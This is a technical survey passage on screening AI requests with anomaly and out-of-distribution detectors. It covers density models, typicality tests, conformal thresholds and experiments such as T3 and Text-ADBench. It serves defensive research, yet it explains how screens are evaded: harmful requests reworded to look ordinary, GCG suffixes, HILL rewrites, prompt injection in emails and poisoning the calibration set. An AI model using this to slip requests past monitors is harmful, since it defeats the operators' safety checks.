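Density can even fail to identify unfamiliar data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a neural network that computes an exact density for any image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. They then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the house numbers were rated more likely by about 3,300 bits per image, even though the training data contained nothing like them.

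The whole distribution of scores shifted, so the result was not caused by a few odd images. Two other types of generative model showed the same effect, and stopping the training early would not have helped. The effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to the photographs. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that unfamiliar data tends to receive high likelihoods when it is "simpler" than the training data.

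A density model can assign higher densities to points from a different distribution than to the data it was fitted to. For example, a model might perfectly fit a normal distribution with 768 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. New points from a distribution with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest, so their average log-density is higher by 768 × 0.375, or 288. A screen that flags only low densities would miss almost all of them. Nalisnick and colleagues similarly attributed the density gap between their image collections partly to differences in mean and variance.

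These experiments used images. The nearest equivalent for text is the perplexity filter. It can fail in a similar way, because a short, conventional sentence can have low perplexity even when the request is harmful.

### The typical set

A year later, the same group proposed a remedy in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019). It builds on the fact that points drawn from a high-dimensional distribution rarely land where its density is highest. In the 768-dimensional example, the density peaks at the centre, but nearly all points lie between about 25.5 and 30 units away, because the much greater volume at that distance outweighs the lower density. This shell is the typical set, defined more generally as the points whose negative log-density is close to its average, which is called the entropy.

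Their test takes a batch of M inputs and computes

| (1/M) × [−log p(x₁) − … − log p(x_M)] − H |,

where H is the average negative log-density of the training data. The batch fails if the result exceeds a threshold, which they set by repeatedly drawing batches from ordinary data held back from training. Because the test uses the absolute difference, it flags inputs whose likelihood is suspiciously high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. It would catch the tight cluster in the example above.

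The repair works better on batches than on single inputs. With the model trained on photographs and a false-positive rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten. A request screen usually has to judge one request at a time, which is even harder than judging pairs. An operator could pool the requests from one account, but an attacker can spread requests over several accounts.

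The test also fails when two kinds of data have similar likelihoods, because it relies on that one number for each input. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave images of letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters. For a model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR photographs were even closer to the average likelihood than new faces were.

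*Trust The Typical* applies the idea to prompts by assuming that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition, meaning that they come from a different population than the reference set. This is plausible for strings of machine-optimised nonsense, but the phishing email is a counterexample. A typicality test can show that a request is unlike past requests in one more way, but it gives no information about q.

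### Density depends on the representation

One might hope that better models will eventually solve these problems. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that they will not, because density is a property of the data and the chosen coordinates together. If an invertible function f turns x into new coordinates z = f(x), no information is lost, but the density becomes

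p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f and its determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it.

For example, if request length is treated as continuous, its density might be 0.004 per token at 10 tokens and 0.0001 per token at 1,000 tokens, so the long request looks 40 times rarer. If the operator instead records the natural logarithm of the length, each density is multiplied by the length and becomes 0.04 and 0.1. The short request now looks 2.5 times rarer, although the requests are the same and both units are valid.

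Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can make any continuous distribution uniform, under mild conditions. Every point then has the same density, so both density scoring and the typicality test become useless. Changing a single coordinate can give every point an almost arbitrary density. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if an embedding follows a bell-shaped distribution, the points in its sparse regions aren't necessarily the suspicious ones.

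The detectors described earlier differ in how sensitive they are to the way features are represented. Mahalanobis distance stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, provided the operator refits the mean and covariance. Changing a feature's units does not affect Isolation Forest, but taking the feature's logarithm changes where the random cuts fall. A nearest-neighbour score changes if the operator doubles one feature.

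Le Lan and Dinh answer the objection that nobody chooses coordinates to mislead a detector by pointing out that people rarely choose them to suit it either. Their formula applies to continuous data, but they note a similar problem with text, where the probability of a message depends on how a program divides it into tokens and even on the language it is in. Their proofs show what can go wrong in the worst case, but give little indication of how often it does in practice. Developers train embeddings to place similar meanings together, so these coordinates are not arbitrary, and the training may well put many harmful requests in sparse regions. In that case, the useful information about harm comes from the embedding, and an operator can confirm it only by testing on harmful examples.

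One partial fix is to score requests by the ratio p(x) / b(x), where b is a background density describing where anomalies are expected. Changing coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. But choosing b amounts to guessing q. Ordinary density scoring also depends on such a guess, because it implicitly assumes a uniform b. An operator who estimates b from known attacks has in effect built a supervised classifier.

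### When detection is learnable

A more general question in learning theory is whether any algorithm that sees only ordinary data can learn to recognise unfamiliar data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, defines the task as learnable if there is an algorithm whose error approaches the lowest achievable as its sample grows, for every pair of ordinary and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

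If all pairs of ordinary and anomalous request distributions are allowed, the task is not learnable, because some pairs overlap. For example, a company's hired tester and a criminal might both ask for the same network scan in the same words. The best decision then depends on how many such requests come from each, which can't be learned from a sample of ordinary requests.

Fang and colleagues prove that even when ordinary and unfamiliar data don't overlap, detection can remain unlearnable for families of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family is. In supervised learning, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability. They also find that when only finitely many ordinary distributions are possible, detection is learnable if and only if a single classifier can come close to the best possible result both on the ordinary data and on every kind of unfamiliar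 data that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are somewhat more optimistic. They relax the definition of learnability so that the sample size needed may differ from one distribution to another, with no common limit. Even then, a lack of overlap between ordinary and unfamiliar data is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many distributions of ordinary data, some of which leave room for unfamiliar data right beside the sampled points.

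Detection becomes learnable if a gap of at least a known size τ separates the two kinds of data. The proposed algorithm considers every pair of distributions that could have produced the sample and rejects any point that would be unfamiliar under at least one of them. With a known gap, this means accepting everything within τ of a past request, which is the nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. Without a gap, detection is still learnable if the two kinds of data don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly. In both cases, there is a common limit on the sample size if the ordinary data also fits within a region of known maximum size.

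Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data has such convenient properties. Whether requests have them probably depends on the attack. A suffix of random-looking symbols may leave a wide gap between the attack and ordinary requests in a suitable representation, but a politely worded request with a bad purpose probably leaves no gap.

### The record in network security

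Anomaly detection has a long history in network security. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why operators hardly used detectors based on machine learning, even though there was a large research literature on them and machine learning had done well at spam filtering and product recommendation. They gave several reasons, some of which apply to AI requests better than others.

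Their central point was that machine learning is better at finding things similar to known examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter trains on both spam and ordinary mail, while an anomaly detector trains only on normal examples. This point applies directly to requests to AI systems, and the learnability results give it a firmer basis. But AI companies can collect or generate many examples of harmful requests, so they can train a classifier instead. An anomaly detector is then most useful for attacks that the examples don't cover. Axelsson noted that in a large test sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the detection rates of signature-based systems fell sharply on attacks they had not seen before.

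Sommer and Paxson also pointed to a semantic gap. A detector flags something as unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it matters. The same gap exists for AI requests. No usage policy has a rule about being 35 units from the nearest past request, so a reviewer has to work out what, if anything, is wrong.

False alarms were another reason, because each one took up an analyst's time. This is less of a problem for AI operators, because a guard model can check a flagged request in a fraction of a second. Network security rarely had an automatic second check of similar quality. The argument still applies wherever a flag leads to a refusal or to human review.

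Diverse normal traffic also makes anomaly detection harder. Sommer and Paxson found that network activity varies far more than people expect, even over short periods, and open-ended conversation presumably varies even more. A chatbot that only handles parcel deliveries receives a much narrower range of requests, so anomaly detection should suit it better than a general assistant. This agrees with their advice to give a detector a narrow, well-defined task.

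They also complained about a lack of realistic public data for testing. AI safety researchers have plenty of public attack prompts, but companies keep most ordinary traffic private, and a false-positive rate measured on a clean set of sample questions may be far below the rate on real traffic. Finally, attackers adapt, and this is easier with AI requests. Rewording a request takes almost no effort, and a language model can do it automatically, while a network attack often has to keep a particular technical form to work.

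### Setting a threshold with conformal p-values

Suppose an operator has chosen a detector and accepts its limits. The threshold still needs a justification that doesn't depend on the scores following a known distribution. Conformal p-values provide one. Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, describe the standard version, which Bates and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2023. The operator splits past ordinary requests in two, fits the detector on one part and scores the other, called the calibration set. With n calibration requests, the p-value of a new request is

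p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

Suppose there are 999 calibration requests and 4 of them score at least as high as the new request. The new request's p-value is then (1 + 4)/(999 + 1) = 0.005. A rule that flags every request with a p-value of 0.01 or less would flag it.

When an ordinary new request is ranked together with the 999 calibration requests, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top ten. This holds even for a poor detector, though a poor detector will catch few harmful requests. The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets. The true false-positive rate varies from one set of 999 to another, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so rates of 0.7% or 1.3% would not be unusual.

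An operator who cares more about precision than about the false-positive rate may want to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged requests that are ordinary. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate below a level α in a batch of m requests. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k requests. With p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.045, 0.2 and 0.6 and α = 5%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure flags two requests. Flagging every request with a p-value below 5% would also flag the third.

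The base rate limits this procedure too. Suppose again that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and α = 10%. To flag 100 requests, the procedure needs 100 p-values of at most 100 × 0.1/1,000,000, or 0.00001. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the operator needs at least 99,999 calibration requests, and the harmful requests have to score higher than all of them. With only 999 calibration requests, the procedure could flag nothing unless at least 10,000 requests scored higher than every calibration request.

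Splitting the data also wastes some of it, and a different random split can flag different requests. Lee and colleagues avoid the split by using all the reference data for both fitting and comparison, and their tests include malicious prompts. In all these methods, a discovery is a request drawn from a different distribution than the reference set. If a knitting magazine recommends the chatbot and thousands of knitters arrive, flagging their requests counts as correct. A 10% false discovery rate therefore does not mean that 90% of flagged requests are harmful.

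### Drift and attackers

The guarantee assumes that the calibration scores and the score of a new ordinary request are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Requests drawn independently from one unchanging source meet this condition, provided the operator keeps the calibration requests out of the fitting step or uses a method that treats old and new requests alike. Otherwise the detector will score new ordinary requests as more unusual than the calibration requests and raise too many alarms.

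Real traffic changes with school terms, news and product launches. Suppose ordinary scores follow a bell curve and the operator sets the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. If the average score then increases by half a standard deviation, the rate rises to 3.4%, and the service with a million daily requests gets about 34,000 false flags instead of 10,000. The p-values give no sign of this change. Lee and colleagues extend their method to shifts in ordinary traffic, but the operator has to know what the shift is.

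The simplest attack is to word harmful requests so that they score like ordinary ones. The false-positive guarantee still holds, because it covers only ordinary requests, but it sets no minimum on recall. An attacker can also corrupt the calibration set. This is a version of a danger Axelsson mentions, that an intruder may teach a self-learning system to accept his behaviour. If the attacker plants 10 extremely strange requests among the 999 used for calibration, any request that scores below them has a p-value of at least 11/1,000, so a rule that flags p ≤ 0.01 will miss it. Recalibrating often on recent traffic limits the harm from drift but gives an attacker more chances to plant such requests, so the operator needs some way to vet what goes into the calibration set.

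## Experiments with detectors fitted on ordinary prompts

Experiments can test whether harmful requests tend to fall in the sparse regions of an embedding. In most of the studies below, researchers fitted detectors on texts they considered ordinary and measured how well the detectors' scores separated similar texts from anomalous or harmful ones. The results range from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and much of the variation seems to depend on where the harmful texts came from.

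### Does the embedding or the detector matter more?

*Text-ADBench* compares embeddings and detectors on text that was not written for AI systems. Its 12 tasks draw on eight public collections, which include news articles, film reviews, text messages, office emails, scientific abstracts and Wikipedia entries. Each task treats some categories as normal and others as anomalous. In one task, the detector learns from legitimate text messages and should flag spam. In another, it learns from the emails of two heavy users at the energy company Enron and should flag emails from accounts with only one message.

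The researchers combined ten detectors with 33 embeddings. The embedding models range from GloVe, which gives every word a fixed vector, to versions of LLaMA and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters and three commercial OpenAI models. Some models appear several times with different pooling, the step that combines a text's token vectors into a single vector.

The choice of embedding affects AUROC somewhat more than the choice of detector. When the published AUROCs are averaged over all tasks and detectors, embeddings range from 0.61 to 0.81. When they are averaged over all tasks and embeddings, detectors range from 0.63 to 0.79. Embeddings also have the wider range in 11 of the 12 tasks, partly because there are more embeddings than detectors to choose from. Their range is widest on spam, where the average detector scored 0.40 with GloVe and 0.91 with one version of LLaMA-2. For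 one version of Mistral, changing only the pooling, from the average over all tokens to the vector of the final token, raised the mean AUROC from 0.69 to 0.76.

Elaborate detectors had little advantage over simple ones. With the best embedding for each task, nearest neighbours averaged 0.91 and the one-class support vector machine 0.90, and none of the three neural-network detectors did better. Isolation Forest averaged only 0.81. These figures are optimistic, because choosing the best embedding for a task requires labelled anomalies. Averaged over all embeddings, nearest neighbours scored 0.78 and Isolation Forest 0.68.

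The detectors did much worse on one set of film reviews, where positive reviews counted as normal and negative ones as anomalous. None averaged above 0.57. In a smaller experiment, the researchers put 100 normal texts into the prompt of a Mistral chat model and asked it to score new ones. It reached 0.73 on these reviews, while nearest neighbours and a neural network working on embeddings reached 0.50 to 0.55. Averaged over all 12 tasks, however, the chat model scored 0.56 and the embedding methods 0.77 to 0.81. Distances between embeddings evidently reflect a text's topic more reliably than its attitude to the topic. This matters for screening, because a request to write a phishing email and a request to recognise one also share a topic.

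### Malicious prompts with a limit on false discoveries

Lee and colleagues tested their conformal method on real prompts, using Isolation Forest. For each run they drew 2,000 benign prompts as the reference set and 100 test prompts, 80 benign and 20 malicious. They had 12 candidate detectors, one for each combination of forest size (50, 100, 200 or 400 trees) and embedding (OpenAI, OctoAI or MiniLM). They compressed each embedding to 40 dimensions before fitting the forests.

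An operator without labelled attacks can't tell which of the 12 candidate detectors is best, so the method chooses separately for each test prompt. It ranks the candidates by roughly how many of the prompts each would flag, then combines the scores of the top three. The ranking treats the test prompt as interchangeable with the reference prompts, which preserves the statistical guarantee.

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times at each of four limits on the false discovery rate, from 10% to 40%. The average share of benign prompts among those flagged stayed below the limit in all four cases. The method's recall came close to that of the best single forest chosen with hindsight. It was generally higher than that of methods that split the reference set, even when those methods also used their best candidate.

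The mathematics guarantees the false-discovery result, because the benign test prompts came from the same pool as the reference prompts. Recall is more informative, but the high share of malicious prompts made high recall easier to achieve. With 20 malicious prompts in 100 and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can flag all 20 even if 39 of the 2,000 reference prompts score as high. With only one malicious prompt in 100, it could flag that prompt only if no more than one reference prompt scored as high.

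The method also evaluates prompts in batches, so an operator would have to wait for a batch to fill before deciding on any request in it. This makes the method better suited to a daily review than to a check that runs before the model answers.

### Trust The Typical

*Trust The Typical* reports much stronger results on 18 benchmarks. Its detector, T3, starts from about 40,000 safe prompts drawn equally from public collections such as Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant. The appendix also lists Anthropic's hh-rlhf as a source, although the main text says that collection contains extensive toxic content.

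T3 embeds every text with three models (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scales each embedding to length 1. Around each reference prompt it draws a ball that reaches to the prompt's k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. Around each new text it draws a ball that reaches to the text's k-th nearest neighbour among the other texts under test. It then computes four features in each of the three embeddings:

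1. whether the new text lies inside at least one reference prompt's ball;
2. how many of those balls it lies inside, divided by k times the number of reference prompts;
3. the share of reference prompts that lie inside the new text's own ball;
4. whether that ball contains any reference prompt at all.

The researchers call these precision, density, recall and coverage, but this precision and recall are unrelated to the precision and recall of a screen. Each text gets 12 numbers, which a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine, fitted on the numbers for safe prompts, turns into an anomaly score. T3 therefore applies a standard detector to a description of each text's neighbourhood, while the methods in *Text-ADBench* apply one to the embedding itself.

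The table gives results for both versions on seven benchmarks. OffensEval consists of offensive social media posts, and the others mainly of harmful requests. The last column shows results for PolyGuard, a guard model trained on labelled examples.

| Source of harmful texts | AUROC, mixture | AUROC, support vector machine | Reported FPR@95, mixture | Reported FPR@95, support vector machine | AUROC, PolyGuard |
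|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.989 | 0.994 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.783 |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 15.8% | 17.3% | 0.867 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 53.6% | 45.4% | 0.790 |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 67.0% | 58.5% | 0.860 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 59.0% | 68.0% | 0.850 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 78.5% | 87.6% | 0.807 |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 81.4% | 87.6% | 0.801 |

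T3 is nearly perfect on OffensEval, good on AdvBench, and not far above chance on XSTest. PolyGuard has a higher AUROC than both versions on the last four benchmarks, even though the test put it at a disadvantage. PolyGuard normally judges a prompt together with an answer, but the researchers paired every prompt with the same made-up refusal.

T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with 1,000 safe reference prompts rather than 40,000, so a new service could fit it early.

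### What the reported error rates measure

*Trust The Typical* defines FPR@95 in the usual way, as a share of the safe prompts, but its published figures don't fit that definition. One experiment used HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful commands as a student's questions, with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. The reported FPR@95 of 4.35% matches 2 of the 46 harmful prompts, whereas 10 of the 250 safe prompts would be 4.0% and 11 would be 4.4%. On OR-Bench, with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe test prompts, the mixture's 22.17% matches 133 of the harmful prompts, and no whole number of safe prompts gives that percentage.

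The rates therefore appear to be shares of the harmful prompts. The calculation most likely treated safe prompts as the class to detect, as some research on out-of-distribution detection does. Each rate would then be the share of harmful texts that T3 misses when it lets 95% of safe ones through, a false-positive rate of 5%. On that reading, T3 misses 2.0% of the OffensEval posts and 58.5% to 67% of the HarmBench requests.

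OffensEval is easy and HarmBench is hard under either reading, but the number of safe requests an operator would have to check again differs. At a 5% false-positive rate, a service with a million requests a day would have to send about 50,000 safe ones to a second check. Under the definition as written, the 2.0% on OffensEval would mean sending about 20,000.

The headline improvement also depends on the choice of baseline. *Trust The Typical* describes T3's 2.0% on OffensEval as a 37-fold reduction from the best baseline, the guard model DuoGuard, at 75.2%. In the same results, Google's Perspective API, a commercial service for detecting toxic comments, scored 51.7%, and the reduction from that is about 26-fold. On another set of toxic comments, Perspective API did slightly better than T3, with 14.1% against 17.2%.

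Several guard models have a reported FPR@95 of exactly 100%. These models give verdicts rather than fine-grained scores, and the researchers converted each verdict into one of a few fixed numbers. If no other threshold reaches the required 95%, the only one left is the extreme threshold that treats every prompt the same, which gives an error rate of 100%. A figure of 100% is therefore weak evidence about how useful a guard's verdicts are. When the researchers instead used the probability that Llama Guard 3 assigned to its verdict, its FPR@95 on OffensEval fell to 70%.

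### AUROCs below 0.5

The same study ran simpler detectors directly on embeddings, and many of them had an AUROC below 0.5 on harmful requests. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.23 on XSTest and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct. An AUROC of 0.22 means that a random safe prompt gets a higher anomaly score than a random harmful one 78% of the time. An operator who sent the highest-scoring requests to a second check would catch fewer harmful ones than if they chose requests at random.

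Many safe prompts lie farther from the average than harmful requests do, likely because the safe collections are varied. They contain recipes, code, poems and pasted documents, while a benchmark of harmful requests often consists of short, plainly worded sentences. Theory predicts this pattern when harmful requests cluster within ordinary traffic.

Reversing the scores would raise the 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct to 0.78, but it would lower Mahalanobis distance's 0.73 on OffensEval to 0.27. Someone who has only ordinary prompts can't know which direction is right.

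Nearest neighbours also scored below 0.5 on four of the six sets of harmful requests, including 0.22 on BeaverTails, but scored 0.77 to 0.84 on toxic posts and comments. Many of the other baselines came from image recognition and needed a classifier, so the researchers trained one to tell safe text from synthetic text. Any poor results from those baselines may partly reflect this adaptation, which nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance did not need.

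### Harm or source?

In most of these experiments, the harmful texts came from a benchmark and the safe ones from the held-out part of the safe collections, so a detector can succeed by recognising a text's source instead of its harmfulness. Social media posts, offensive or not, differ from instructions to an assistant in length, spelling, punctuation and purpose. T3 might well flag a harmless post that a user pasted in for translation. Checking this would require testing it on harmless posts.

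The results in the table fit this explanation. T3 does best on the texts that least resemble requests to an assistant, and worst on XSTest, whose prompts are short, simple questions. AdvBench is a partial exception because it consists of instructions, but many of them closely resemble one another, which helps T3 for a reason explained below.

Another experiment used WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts labelled for harm. T3 reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.89 on the human-labelled part. The researchers again took the safe prompts from their own collections, and they counted every prompt written in an adversarial style as harmful, even if it was labelled harmless. A detector that recognised only this style would have correctly flagged many of the prompts counted as harmful.

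T3 also scored almost the same in 14 languages, with AUROCs of 0.977 to 0.982 for the support vector machine on a translated set of toxic prompts. *Trust The Typical* takes this as a sign that harmful content has a common geometric pattern in every language, but a consistent difference between the benchmark and the safe prompts could produce the same result. Testing harmless prompts from the same source, translated into the same languages, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

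Two experiments took the safe and harmful texts from the same source. In the first, the safe texts were answers in hh-rlhf that people had preferred, and the harmful texts were the answers they had rejected. Every method scored about 0.5. The researchers attribute this to toxic content in the preferred answers, which is plausible, but detectors that rely on differences between sources would also score this way. The result is weak evidence about harm either way, because people can reject an answer merely for being less helpful.

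The second, more informative experiment used both the harmless prompts in OR-Bench that sound harmful and the prompts that really are harmful. The researchers fitted T3 on 3,500 of the harmless prompts and tested it on 1,500 others and 600 harmful ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 with the mixture and 0.93 with the support vector machine, so a detector fitted on prompts that closely match the traffic can separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. The reported FPR@95 was 22.2% and 25.2%, respectively. Llama Guard 3, which was not fitted on OR-Bench prompts, had a lower FPR@95 of 14.8%, although its AUROC was also slightly lower at 0.89. Differences in style between the two parts of OR-Bench may still have helped T3.

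T3 distinguished the 46 politely worded HILL attacks from safe Dolly prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, but it may have detected the attacks' phrasing rather than their harmful purpose. All the attacks came from one rewriting method, which gave them the style of a student's questions. Testing T3 on harmless questions in the same style would show which it detects.

The operator of a service with a narrow purpose may want to detect prompts on unfamiliar topics. When the safe set consisted of mathematics problems and the anomalies were about philosophy, literature or cooking, almost every method was close to perfect, including some that did badly on harmful prompts.

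### Requests that arrive alone

The third and fourth features of T3 depend on which other texts are in the batch. When a batch contains hundreds of offensive posts, each post has close neighbours among the others, so its ball stays small and contains no reference prompts. Both features are then zero, and the post stands out. The same happens with instructions that are very similar to one another, as in AdvBench.

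However, the two features carry practically no information about a harmful request that is the only one in its batch. Suppose k is 5 and a batch contains 999 ordinary requests and one harmful one. The ball around the harmful request has to grow until it reaches five ordinary requests. The reference prompts come from the same population as those five, so the ball contains on average 5/1,000, or 0.5%, of the reference prompts. This is true however far the harmful request is from the others, because a more distant request gets a larger ball. The ball around an ordinary request also contains about 0.5% of the reference prompts.

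The researchers measured how much T3 depends on these features by leaving them out. On four benchmarks, using only the first two features instead of all four raised the reported FPR@95 from between 0.1% and 1.6% to between 21% and 35%, and lowered the AUROC from above 0.99 to between 0.95 and 0.97. The two-feature results are probably the better guide to performance on requests that arrive one at a time, though the possible difference in sources affects them as well.

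To judge a single request, the operator would have to supply other texts for comparison, such as the last thousand requests. At a base rate of 0.01%, about one in ten groups of 1,000 requests would contain a harmful request, and about one in 200 would contain more than one. If the requests were independent, about one in 200,000 batches of 32, the size the researchers used in their speed test, would contain two harmful requests.

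Real attacks are often not independent. Someone who sends hundreds of variations of one jailbreak within an hour would produce the tight cluster that these features detect, but a class of students who all paste in the same unusual homework question would too.

### Sensitivity to the embedding, and speed

T3's performance also depends on the embedding model. When the researchers repeated the tests with larger embedding models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reported FPR@95 on OffensEval was between 28% and 41%, compared with 2.0% to 2.5% in the main experiment. *Trust The Typical* presents these tests as evidence that T3's advantage comes from the method and not the embedding, because T3 still beat the simpler detectors. But the tests also show that a larger embedding model can make T3 much worse. Like the results in *Text-ADBench*, they suggest that an operator can't assume a score achieved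 with one embedding will carry over to another.

In a speed test, T3 ran inside vLLM and checked answers roughly every 20 tokens. Generating answers to 500 prompts took 6.44 seconds with T3 and 6.34 without it, an overhead of 1.5%. For 5,000 prompts, it took 40.29 seconds with T3 and 38.01 without it, an overhead of 6%. T3 ran alongside the model on the same graphics processor, so it did much of its work when the processor would otherwise have been idle.

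Several details limit how far these figures apply to a request screen. The answers came from OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, and one of T3's three embedding models is almost five times that size. A larger model would take longer to write an answer, which would reduce T3's share of the time but also leave less idle capacity. The reference set contained only 1,000 prompts, so searching for neighbours took less work than it would with 40,000. Checking a request once, before the model starts, is also a different task from checking an answer repeatedly as the model writes it.

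A separate measurement on finished texts is closer to that task. For a batch of eight, T3 took about 69 milliseconds, DuoGuard 41, PolyGuard 256 and Llama Guard 677. T3 is therefore fast enough to screen texts before they reach a guard like Llama Guard, but DuoGuard, a small supervised classifier, is faster.

### Methods that add knowledge of attacks

Some methods that researchers present as anomaly detection rely on information about attacks. In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) look for prompt injection in emails. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that a model reads, to redirect what the model does. Their method embeds an email and a clean counterpart, and computes a drift score of 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so identical embeddings score 0. They fit a mixture of two bell curves to all the drift scores,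 one for clean emails and one for injected ones, and place the threshold near where the curves cross.

One study tested four embedding models on 51,603 pairs, about half of which contained an injection. Recall was 82% for the smallest model and 94% to 95% for the other three. The reported false-positive rates are 1.7% to 5.5%, but the reported accuracy and recall imply rates of 0.3% to 4.1%.

Sekar and colleagues first trained each embedding model on pairs labelled as clean or injected, so the method is partly a supervised classifier, although the name "zero-shot" suggests that it needs no training on attacks. The method also needs a clean version of every message, which an operator rarely has for an email from a stranger. It would suit cases where the operator has the original on file, such as a form letter that comes back with additions.

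Another difficulty is that the threshold is chosen to flag about half of all messages, subject to a 3% limit on false positives. This works when half of the messages contain injections. If only one in 10,000 did, the second bell curve would probably fit some unusual group of clean emails, and most messages above the threshold would be harmless.

In *SelfGuard*, Jing, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a detector for requests that combine an image with text, using only harmless pairs and artificial attacks made by altering those pairs in three ways. The first breaks the match between image and text, for instance by swapping in the text of another pair or covering part of the image. The second inserts a harmful concept from a prepared list into both the text and the image. The third wraps the text in a jailbreak-style template, sometimes with a distracting phrase in the image.

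The detector learns a separate score for each kind of alteration. A small classifier estimates whether the image and text belong together. A second component compares each input with the list of harmful concepts and learns to match harmless inputs about equally with all of them. A third learns to keep a harmless rewording close to the original while moving the templated version away. The final score is a weighted sum of the three scores.

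This avoids collecting real attacks, but the altered pairs are a guess about what attacks look like. If someone uploads a clear photograph of a chemical and asks how to turn it into a poison, the image and text match and there is no template. Only the concept score can help flag the request, and it depends on which concepts are in the list. Jing and colleagues argue that unfamiliar harmful concepts can still produce an abnormal pattern of matches to the list, which would make the method less dependent on a complete list. A user who accidentally attaches the wrong photograph also creates a mismatch, despite having no harmful purpose.

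An operator who has labelled examples of real attacks can train an ordinary classifier on the embeddings. In 2024, before the methods above, Ayub and Majumdar trained random forests on embeddings of benign and malicious prompts. According to Lee and colleagues, who reused their data, the forests recognised new malicious prompts. At run time, a random forest needs about as much computation as an Isolation Forest on the same embedding, because both pass the request through a set of trees. The main extra work is collecting labels and keeping them up to date.

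The random forest learns from the labels which directions in the embedding separate harmful prompts from benign ones, even if the harmful prompts lie close to the centre of ordinary traffic, where Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance. But a supervised classifier can also learn to recognise a prompt's source instead of its harmfulness if its malicious and benign examples come from different collections. It is therefore just as necessary to test supervised classifiers on harmful and benign prompts from one source, which OR-Bench makes possible.

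## Experiments with sequence models on tokens and agent steps

An embedding reduces a whole request to one list of numbers, so a short strange passage inside a long request may barely change it. Sequence detectors score a request token by token, in order, which makes them well suited to detecting attacks that add a machine-optimised suffix to a harmful question. The same approach works for AI agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps, because each run leaves an ordered record of those steps.

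### Perplexity over a whole prompt and over a window

A token's surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the language model assigns to it, and perplexity is e raised to the average surprise. Suppose a request has 100 tokens. The first 90 are an ordinary question with an average surprise of 2.5, and the last 10 are a gibberish suffix with an average of 8. The overall average is (90 × 2.5 + 10 × 8)/100 = 3.05, which gives a perplexity of about 21. A short, harmless question with an average surprise of 3.3 has a perplexity of about 27, so any perplexity threshold that flags the request with the suffix also flags the harmless question.

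Windowed perplexity avoids this by averaging over short stretches and keeping the highest result. If the filter divides the request into blocks of 10 tokens, the last block, which holds the suffix, has a perplexity of e^8, or about 2,980, while the others are near 12. But fixed blocks can split the suffix. If it started five tokens earlier, with five ordinary tokens after it, it would fill half of each of two blocks, and the highest perplexity would fall to about 190. A 10-token window that slides forward one token at a time will always cover the whole suffix in one of its positions.

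*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both filters against GCG, an attack that appends an optimised nonsense suffix to the prompt. Both flagged every GCG prompt and passed every plainly worded harmful question in AdvBench, so they detected the suffix rather than the harmful purpose. Wang and colleagues later caught only 38% of GCG prompts with a whole-prompt filter, which suggests the result depends heavily on details such as the threshold.

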